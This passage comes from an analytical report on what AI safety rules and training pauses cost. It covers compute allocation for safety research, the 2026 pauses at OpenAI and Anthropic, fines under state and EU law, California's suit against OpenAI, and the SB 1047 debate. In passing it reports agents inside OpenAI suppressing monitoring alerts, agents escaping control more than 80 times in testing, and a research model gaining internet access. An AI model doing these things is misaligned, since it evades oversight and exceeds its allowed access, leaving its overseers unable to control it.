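| The call in *Science* | A third of the research budget, counting only computing | $3.7 billion |
| Proposed full minimum | 25% of all computing | $5 billion |

The 20% pledge comes out lowest, well below the proposed 5% minimum.

The $1 billion also leaves out the value of whatever else the company would have done with the computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned at least $6.80 in revenue for every dollar of computing that served paying customers. If revenue fell in proportion, taking $1 billion of computing from those customers would reduce sales by almost $7 billion. The loss would probably be much smaller, because a company short of computing could raise prices or drop its least valuable work first. Taking the computing from capability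 research would protect current sales but delay the next model.

### Gan's model of who should give up the computing

Gan's November 2026 paper compares these two sources. It models a company in the period between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The company's computing doubles every six months and it divides the total as follows:

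| Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 45% |

The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of the computing power it gets. Halving its share therefore cuts its speed by about 29%, and the company finishes 4.1 months later. The delay would be longer if the company's total computing power weren't growing.

Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later risk. Half of this learning happens without dedicated computing, for example by studying models already in use, and the other half has diminishing returns:

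*speed of safety learning, relative to the baseline = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)*

Moving five percentage points of computing power into safety doubles safety's share to 10% but speeds up learning by only about 21%. If the five points come from customer services, the value of those services falls by about 6% during the 18 months, and every new capability still arrives on time. If they come from capability research, the company finishes about 18 days late.

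The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but the company also spends longer operating models that are already dangerous. With Gan's baseline numbers, the extra research time matters more, so taking computing power from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers.

Customers also lose something from a delay, and the size of that loss determines which source involves the smaller loss overall. Once the company finishes, it no longer needs capability research, which frees half of its computing. Each month of delay deprives customers of a large improvement in service if they can use that computing immediately, but of much less if they can't.

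Gan puts both losses on one scale, an index of the value of services to customers. The comparison starts from a company that has already raised its safety share to 14.8% at customers' expense:

| Source of the extra computing | Reduction in risk | Services lost | Risk reduction per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.29 | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed computing | 4.10 | 66.1 | 0.062 |
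| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 4.10 | 37.1 | 0.111 |

If customers would still receive more than 63.5% of all computing after the company finishes reallocating it, taking the extra safety computing from their share is cheaper than taking it from capability research. Below 63.5%, some should come from capability research too.

The threshold depends heavily on how computing is divided at the start. If capability research already takes more than 64%, a small cut delays it so little that it is the better place to take computing from, however much customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts for early 2026 suggest that its share is that high, though the 73% of computing that did not serve paying customers includes free users and internal work. The threshold also rises if customers value each addition of computing less than the last, because large cuts then hurt them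 more. Under one plausible assumption of this kind, capability research should always contribute some computing.

The model's risk figures are assumptions, not forecasts. Gan took the main one, a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI if development proceeds at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example". A constant safety share of 14.8% lowers that chance to 58%, and using more of the safety computing early lowers it to 51%. If the starting chance is 25%, the best early-heavy plan lowers it to 14%. The 63.5% threshold is the same in both cases, so who should pay does not depend on how likely loss of control is.

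The result does depend on other simplifications. Gan models a single company whose rivals do not react, and measures customers' losses in services rather than money. The baseline also assumes that safety research never improves capabilities. Gan relaxed this assumption and tested which unknowns matter most to a regulator setting the shares. Uncertainty about how productive safety research is made little difference. Uncertainty about whether it also advances capabilities mattered far more, because research that does so offsets part of the delay and leaves room for a larger safety share. If customers can use all the freed computing, a regulator who doesn't know whether safety research advances capabilities could leave the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed one would.

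## The cost of delay and legal penalties

Gan's model measures a delay in days and in services that customers lose. The same delay costs a developer money through idle chips, later sales and customers who leave for a rival. At a leading company, these losses can be far larger than the cost of testing and paperwork, and the fines in the state laws are tiny by comparison.

### Idle chips, later sales and lost customers

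A company that has reserved computing for a training run pays for it whether or not the run goes ahead. Its loss depends on what else the chips can do in the meantime:

*idle computing = daily cost of the computing × days of delay × share of its value lost*

OpenAI's 2026 computing budget of about $50 billion comes to $137 million a day. If a halted run used a tenth of that, leaving its chips idle for two weeks would cost about $190 million. If the company moved the chips to other work worth three quarters as much, the loss would fall to about $48 million.

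A later release also postpones the income from the new model:

*later sales = extra weekly revenue × share left after the cost of serving customers × weeks of delay*

The extra revenue is only what the new model would add to the sales of existing ones. Some customers may also switch to a rival during the delay and stay there after the new model comes out:

*lost position = yearly revenue from those customers × share left after the cost of serving them × years until they return*

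The count of years starts when the delayed model is released, because the figure for later sales already includes all the company's earlier losses.

The costs of idle computing and later sales also overlap, because chips are valuable to a developer for the revenue they help it earn. If a delay leaves $50 million of chips idle and costs $150 million in later sales, the company is $150 million worse off, not $200 million, because it would have paid the $50 million anyway. The idle-computing formula is most useful when no release slips. When one does, chips add to the loss in sales only if the company has to rent extra ones to catch up, and the value of any useful work the redirected chips do should be subtracted from that loss.

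A delay that the law imposes on all competitors would cost each of them less than the same delay would cost a company acting alone, because few customers would have a reason to leave. If customers providing 2% of Anthropic's revenue left for a year, the company would lose about $1.2 billion at its third-quarter rate of sales, assuming that 85% of revenue remains after the cost of serving customers. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a game in which both players would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting.

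A US law would not bind Chinese developers, though. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers kept going.

### The pauses of 2026

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
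| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks in August | The Hugging Face attack and the possible cyber abilities of its Astra model |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better alignment and protection of the weights |
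| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days after training | An experiment with slowing AI's improvement of AI |

No law required any of these pauses. The companies chose them, and they could also choose when to end them.

OpenAI's August halt affected reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. When OpenAI announced the halt on 18 August, some work had resumed, but its largest planned run was still on hold. *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, points out that the two weeks must have begun well before the announcement. OpenAI had already said on 7 August that it would suspend work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls.

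OpenAI kept many of its chips busy during the halt with smaller training runs and evaluations, which it used to watch how the models behaved and to test its safeguards, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report in a Chinese financial newspaper. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. The cost in sales was therefore small at first and may appear months later, when it will be hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changes a release date.

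The second halt, which OpenAI described in November, lasted eleven days and also stopped evaluations. Assuming again that a tenth of the company's computing stood completely idle, the halt would have cost about $150 million.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said no safety or security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects. At $600,000 each, they cost at least $60 million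 a year. Anthropic would have paid them anyway, so it gives up the capabilities work they would have done rather than additional money.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a pause costs, or whether it delays much work. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use the chips for the next stage. If so, the delay would cost almost nothing. Another commenter replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. 刘 describes a similar suspicion about OpenAI, that companies could blame safety for a training run that had gone badly.

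The one interruption in 2026 that a company did not choose came in June, when the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Stopping the sale of finished models is the most expensive kind of delay, because it cuts off income the company already has. Even so, Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was more than $11.5 billion, over twice that of the quarter before, though nobody knows how much higher it would have been without the interruption.

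### How little a training delay slows research

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to a pretraining run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate, described in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research. The forecasters delayed the pretraining run in the model, let all other research continue and measured how much later dangerous capabilities arrived. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

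The effect is small because pretraining is only one part of the work. During the six weeks, researchers can still run experiments, improve their methods and use existing models to help them. They can then apply what they have learned to the run when it starts.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, while Lifland looked at two earlier milestones.

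| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
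| 60–90-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

Successive waits delay development by less than their combined length. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises 14 days as absurdly short and supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts improving itself. Six full stops of 14 days would take 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37. The difference makes sense because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

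These figures depend on one group's model and on uncertain assumptions. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. The figures also measure when capabilities arrive, not what a delay costs. A product can reach customers six weeks late even if the underlying research is delayed by only three days. Amodei can therefore reasonably call six weeks "very substantial" in a commercial race, even though Lifland finds that a six-week wait barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

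A waiting period of this kind does not stop a company from selling the model. Its main cost is slower research:

*cost of a wait = weekly research spending × weeks of waiting × research speed gained from the new model*

Anthropic spends about $375 million a week on research and development. If a new model made that research 10% more productive, waiting 14 days before using it would cost $75 million per model. A 60-day wait would cost about $320 million, and a 90-day wait about $480 million. The 10% is an invented figure. The real gain will probably rise as AI does more of the research, which would make the same wait more expensive.

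### What six weeks are worth to Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. At that rate, a six-week delay that stopped all sales would cost $7.8 billion in revenue, or 40% of the company's yearly research and development spending. This is an upper bound, and the real loss should be much smaller.

The main reason is that Anthropic's current models stay on sale, as Rojas notes. A delay postpones only the additional revenue from the new model, and Anthropic would have spent part of that revenue on the computing needed to serve customers. Anthropic may also make up some of the time after pretraining, for example by having its tests and safeguards ready earlier. The figures in the table are based on a 20% increase in revenue from the new model and a delay of three weeks instead of six.

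| Assumption | Loss |
|---|---|
| All sales stop for six weeks | $7.8 billion |
| Only the extra 20% of revenue is lost | $1.6 billion |
| After the cost of serving customers | $1.3 billion |
| The release slips by three weeks | $0.7 billion |

The loss would be smaller still if customers waited for the new model and then bought more of it. A delay in one market, such as a late launch in the EU, would cause only that market's share of the loss.

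Rapid growth could raise the cost of a delay. Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half between the second and third quarters. If a delay set all of the company's growth back by six weeks, it would eventually lose six weeks of sales at the much higher level it was growing towards, which could exceed $7.8 billion. But a delay would set back all of that growth only if the growth depended entirely on the next model's release date, and sales also depend on how much computing the company can get and how quickly businesses adopt AI.

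Even the lowest figure in the table is about sixty times the earlier illustrative total of $11.3 million for testing, an audit and documentation. On the same assumptions, an obligation that delays a major release by one day could cost Anthropic over $30 million, not counting any effect on its competitive position. How long a required review takes therefore matters far more to a leading developer than what the review costs.

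Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This is weak evidence that the delay cost little, since the price had been volatile and Amodei's essay contained other news.

Delays also cost less when companies can plan for them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Adler's concern was safety, but a company that knows it will have to wait 60 days can also schedule other work for its chips in advance, instead of having to find that work in a hurry when it stops suddenly after an incident.

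### Maximum fines and expected penalties

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If OpenAI had considered only that fine, it would have had little reason to accept the August pause when it could cost tens of millions of dollars.

New York's amended RAISE Act allows civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed ten times as much. Illinois also relies on civil penalties. Because the two laws are so similar, the table below uses New York's amounts as an estimate for Illinois.

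SB 1047 would have set its largest penalties at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The bill valued the computing at average cloud prices, which Cottier and colleagues found to be about twice the cost for a company that owns its chips. For such a company, the fine could therefore have reached about 20% of what it spent on a training run for a first violation, and about 60% for a later one.

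The EU's maximum fine is much higher. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company that wants to include these penalties in its budget can calculate an expected cost:

*expected penalty = chance of a penalty × amount*

The table applies this to a company with a turnover of $50 billion and a training run that cost $1 billion at cloud prices. The assumed chance that the company has to pay the maximum penalty is 5% each year.

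| Law | Maximum fine | For this company | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $100 million, then $300 million | $5 million, then $15 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $50,000 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $50,000, then $150,000 |
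| Illinois act of 2026 | Assumed to match New York | $1 million, then $3 million | $50,000, then $150,000 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1.5 billion | $75 million |

The 5% figure is invented, and these expected costs are probably too high because regulators often fine companies less than the maximum. Trying to comply also lowers a company's chance of a fine, so it would be wrong to add the full cost of compliance to the expected fine of a company that ignores the law.

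The expected fine for a first violation under the three state laws is $50,000, less than half of the $108,000 that AEI gives as its lowest estimate of first-year paperwork costs under the RAISE Act. A company that cared only about fines would save money by skipping an $11.3 million safety programme, unless regulators were likely to fine it for about a dozen separate violations in California or five in New York. The state laws therefore rely on companies wanting to protect their reputations and avoid larger lawsuits.

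The EU fine is based on turnover, so the maximum grows quickly as a company does. Anthropic had revenue of $4.585 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine in 2026 is about $138 million. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.3 billion, so the maximum for the same violation in 2027 will be at least $1 billion.

The €15 million minimum matters most to small developers, since it exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million. It would take well over half the yearly budget of the hypothetical start-up described earlier, which spends $25 million on development. A large company can treat a 5% chance of a fine as an ordinary expense, but a start-up that the fine could bankrupt has reason to consider more than the expected cost.

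### California's suit against OpenAI

Besides being fined for breaking a rule, a company can be held liable and made to pay for harm or give up what it gained. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, and argues that this makes the company a "public nuisance". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it surrender any profits from the risky ones.

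California also accuses OpenAI of unfair and unlawful business practices. The complaint states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then withheld details from investigators, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If each of those incidents had been a separate violation of SB 53, the maximum fines would have totaled about $80 million, or 0.16% of OpenAI's 2026 computing budget. Most of them probably would not qualify, because losing control of an agent in a test is not in itself a violation.

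The case may depend on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. California says the company's poor security made it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and pointed to the safeguards and reports it has produced since July.

The amount at stake is hard to estimate. OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to investors' figures that 刘 cites, so the court would have to decide which profits, if any, came from the practices in question. Court-ordered changes could cost more. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was $6.7 billion, or about $515 million a week. At that rate, an order that kept all its products off the market could cost it up to $515 million in sales each week. An order that only required better isolation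 during tests might add little to what the company is already doing.

This exposure comes from California's public nuisance and unfair business practices laws, which are much older than SB 53, so it is not a cost of the new safety laws. Bonta could have sued on those grounds if SB 53 did not exist. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Compliance could still reduce the expected cost of lawsuits by preventing some incidents and giving a company evidence that it was careful.

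Transparency can also increase that cost. Boone notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. A developer that publishes such findings gives a future opponent evidence that it knew about the danger. Its lawyers will therefore want to review every safety report, and may advise disclosing no more than the law requires.

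## Predictions of deterrence in the SB 1047 debate

Opponents of SB 1047 worried more about lawsuits than about paperwork. In 2024 they predicted that the bill would make AI more expensive to develop, expose developers to liability they could not estimate, end the release of open-weight models, hurt start-ups and drive companies out of California. The main letters on both sides contain no estimate of compliance costs. Most of the forecasters had a stake in the outcome, since developers would have had to obey the law, investors owned parts of companies it might cover, and the bill's author wanted it to pass.

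### Three versions of the bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May. Assembly committees rewrote much of it in June and August, and the legislature approved the final text in late August. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The table draws on analyses by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), and on Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a supporter's commentary on the August text.

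| | April | June and July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP, or with similar performance | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | The same, but the fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million |
| What developers had to do | Rule out hazardous capabilities before training, or add safeguards | Provide "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Take "reasonable care" to avoid that risk |
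| False statements to the state | Perjury | Perjury | Civil penalties |
| New regulator | Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | A nine-member board and no division |
| Outside audits | Optional | Required from 2028 | Required from 2026 |

"Critical harm" mainly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Some of the best-known objections concerned clauses that lawmakers later changed or had already removed.

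### Compliance costs

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, made the fullest case that compliance would be expensive. In its letter of 2 August, the firm argued that the bill's certification rule would "substantially increase the costs of AI development". The rule would have required company officers to describe, under penalty of perjury, the critical harms a model might reasonably cause and the risk that their safety plan would fail to prevent them. The firm wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers" for such work, while start-ups would have to pay outside counsel, who would advise them to list every risk they could think of. It also objected to the safety plan, the cybersecurity rules and the audits, but did not estimate the cost of any of them.

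A rough estimate would have been easy to make. If outside lawyers charged $1,000 an hour and spent 1,000 hours a year on the certificate, their annual fees would be $1 million, or 1% of the cost of the cheapest training run the bill covered.

Wiener did not give a figure either. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), a letter of 1 July, he argued that the large developers had "already publicly committed to perform this safety testing". This argument is about incremental cost and holds only for developers that were keeping their commitments. The Assembly committee also gave no calculation when it wrote that the bill would not create "exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models".

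The August text dropped the perjury clause, which was the basis for the most specific part of Andreessen Horowitz's cost argument. Foley (2024), a law firm's summary of the July text, warned instead that oversight could substantially slow the release of new models. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) pointed out that the bill contained no licensing regime. Developers would therefore not have needed a government agency's approval to release a model, though they still could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk.

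### Liability that developers could not estimate

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, told Wiener in a letter that the bill based its liability rules on "hypothetical guidance" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that nobody yet had standard tests for showing whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Andreessen Horowitz objected to the phrase "reasonable assurance", which the bill explained only as not meaning full or practical certainty.

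A company that cannot tell which precautions a court will accept cannot estimate its chance of losing a lawsuit, and an insurer would struggle to price that risk. That risk could matter far more than lawyers' fees, because $500 million in damage is five times the cost of the cheapest training run the bill covered. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of having to pay that sum gives an expected annual cost of $500,000, while a 1 in 50 chance gives $10 million. No developer had data for choosing between such figures. None of the letters from Lofgren, OpenAI, Anthropic or Andreessen Horowitz cited an insurer or a premium, so the claim that the risk was uninsurable remained a guess.

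Wiener mainly replied that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer, large or small, under ordinary negligence law. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts between developers and users block many such claims. Wiener's argument was stronger, because the rule Andreessen Horowitz cited concerns purely financial losses, while victims of a biological attack would suffer physical harm and would usually have no contract with the developer.

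Wiener was less convincing about what the bill added. He wrote in the July letter that the attorney general could sue only if a developer had skipped its tests or precautions and a catastrophe had followed. But Anthropic wrote that month that the state could seek large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred". Lawmakers then limited the penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk, which would have been unnecessary if the bill had been as narrow as Wiener described.

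Other objections had less basis. Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open letter to the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Marcus pointed out that the bill called for "reasonable safeguards" against severe harms and did not require developers to predict every use.

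Critics were right about one early clause, the "limited duty exemption". It excused a developer from most duties if the developer could show before training that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer has to train a model before testing it. *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by the R Street Institute, warned that the same clause would make developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The Assembly committee also found the clause confusing and removed it in June.

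Lofgren's complaint about missing guidance was partly out of date too. The April text required developers to implement guidance from NIST and other bodies, but by July the bill only required them to consider it. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's supporters, added that NIST had published detailed recommendations that month. Those recommendations were still a draft, so a developer could not be sure that following them would satisfy a court.

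### Open-weight releases

Lofgren also predicted that if developers could be liable for other people's misuse of their models, their "natural response" would be "to stop releasing open-source models." She added in the letter that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers".

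The fear that developers would need a remote off switch was largely mistaken. Wiener replied to Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) that developers only had to be able to shut down models in their own possession. Andreessen Horowitz had noticed that the July text applied this limit to "derivatives" but not to the covered model itself. However, the text counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the duty did not extend to copies that other people had downloaded. The August text explicitly applied the limit to the covered model as well.

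The liability argument was stronger, and the Assembly committee's analysis supports it. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for any version that somebody else had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The committee cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A stranger could therefore change a published model's behaviour at almost no cost, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of so many possible versions.

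The August text made this less severe by covering only harms that the developer had caused or "materially enabled". Wiener presented the new $10 million minimum for fine-tuning as a response to the open-source community's concerns, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The minimum protected companies that adapt models, but once computing became cheap enough for it to matter, it would have left the original developer responsible for more of the adapted versions. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, still warned of "serious harms" to open-source development after the bill passed.

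### Start-ups

More than 130 start-up founders warned in a letter signed with Y Combinator that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech" (Local News Matters, 2024). Li argued in an essay that the bill would "harm our budding AI ecosystem", especially the parts already at a disadvantage (Fortune China, 2024).

Andreessen Horowitz gave more detailed reasons, but most of them do not match the bill's text. It wrote that even early-stage AI start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, and cited the many that had raised more than that from investors for this purpose. Those funds can cover several models and many experiments, but the bill counted only the cost of the computing used to train one model. To be covered, a model also had to use more than 10^26 FLOP in training, and Foley noted that no existing model did. Gemini Ultra, the largest at the time, had used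 about half that amount.

Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. But the June text defined a developer as someone who had trained a covered model or had fine-tuned one with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The firm counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP and expected the number of covered models to at least triple within a year. None of the three was covered, because that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already above 10^26 FLOP.

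Start-ups had better reason to worry about the April text, which had no cost threshold and included any model expected to perform about as well as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. As training methods improved, a small company might have reached that performance cheaply. The $100 million minimum removed this problem.

The bill could still have hurt start-ups indirectly. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that they would have suffered particularly if fear of lawsuits had led companies like Meta to stop publishing weights. Start-ups would then have lost a cheap input, even without having to file any documents themselves.

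### Leaving California

OpenAI (2024) wrote in a letter on 21 August that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It did not tie this prediction to any clause or estimate how many would leave. In most of the letter, OpenAI argues that the federal government should regulate risks to national security. Google claimed that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters.

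Lofgren saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California, and cited Meta's decision not to release an advanced model in Europe. Meta's decision is a precedent for withholding a product, but it does not show that companies move their offices or researchers to avoid a law.

Wiener replied that moving would not help, because the duties would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. To escape them, a company would have had to give up its customers in the world's fifth-largest economy. Andreessen Horowitz objected that this condition was not in the bill's text and that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders. Yet it also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. The further the bill reached beyond California, the less a company would have gained by leaving. The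 bill was vetoed, so no court had to settle the question.

Both sides also argued from California's past. Andreessen Horowitz noted that California ranked ninth among US states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs. These figures predate the bill and do not separate the effects of regulation from those of rents, taxes or industry-wide layoffs. Wiener said similar predictions about California's privacy law had "consistently proven false", but gave no data on company moves.

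Tesla was one of Andreessen Horowitz's examples of companies that had moved or expanded elsewhere. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, who also founded the AI developer xAI, publicly backed SB 1047 that August (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). Musk had already moved Tesla to Texas, but he evidently did not see the bill as a reason to oppose regulation in California.

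### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written, but would do so if lawmakers made all the changes it proposed. They made about half of them:

| Anthropic's request in July | The August text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to another state agency |
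| Limit enforcement before any harm to false statements, a missing or ignored safety plan, and imminent catastrophe | Limited fines to actual harm or imminent risk, but let the attorney general seek court orders earlier |
| Remove the perjury clause | Removed it |
| Remove the rule on uniform prices for computing and models | Removed it |
| Have developers publish a redacted safety plan | Required this |
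| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Set it at $10 million |
| Remove the duty on cloud companies to check large customers | Kept it |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the limit at 72 hours |

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". It expected "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours" and said the amendments had greatly reduced its concern that the bill would hinder innovation. It was still uneasy about the state's power over auditors and about court orders issued before any harm had occurred.

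The amendments hardly reduced the paperwork. Developers would still have had to write a safety plan, test their models, report incidents and pay for a yearly audit, and the audits would have started two years earlier than under the June text. The amendments mainly changed who would decide whether a plan was good enough and when the state could punish a company. Anthropic's new position therefore suggests that uncertainty about enforcement worried it more than the cost of the paperwork.

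Anthropic had an interest in the outcome too. It already had a safety policy like the one the bill required and had applied it to two product launches, so the bill would have added less to its costs than to those of a rival without one. But OpenAI also had such a policy, and it opposed the same text on the same day, so the cost of writing a plan is unlikely to explain why the two companies disagreed.

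In a second letter, dated 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the amendments with "additional flexibility and clarity" but still found substantial problems with the bill's basic design. Anthropic's view later became harsher, and when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the previous year's effort.

### The missing compliance share

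None of the letters from Wiener, Lofgren, OpenAI, Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz gives compliance costs as a percentage of training costs. The Future Society, which supported SB 1047, had already published its estimate for the EU rules, so a method was available. Anthropic came closest in July, when it called its own safety policy "a reasonable burden" for companies able to spend more than $100 million on training a model, but it gave no compliance cost to compare with that figure. The letters include percentages of training cost only for the fines and for Anthropic's proposed threshold for fine-tuned models.

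The Future Society's figure of $1.53 million for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have been about 1.5% of the $100 million minimum cost of a covered training run. The earlier $11.3 million illustration, which included a team of fifty testers, would have been about 11%. Both percentages would have been roughly twice as high for a company that owned its chips, and several times lower when measured against the whole development budget.

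So a developer with no safety programme could have faced a noticeable expense on its first covered model, but one already doing most of the required work would have paid much less. This addresses the claim about direct compliance costs and much of the claim that start-ups would struggle to pay for lawyers and auditors. It does not address the claims about liability and open weights, because a company can afford the paperwork and still fear a lawsuit that costs more than the model. The prediction that companies would leave California depends on both kinds of cost. Few would move to save $1 million a year, but some might if they thought it would spare them an unpredictable liability.

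### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) did not give developers' compliance costs as a reason for the veto, and mentioned cost only as a way of deciding which models to regulate. He mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and for applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

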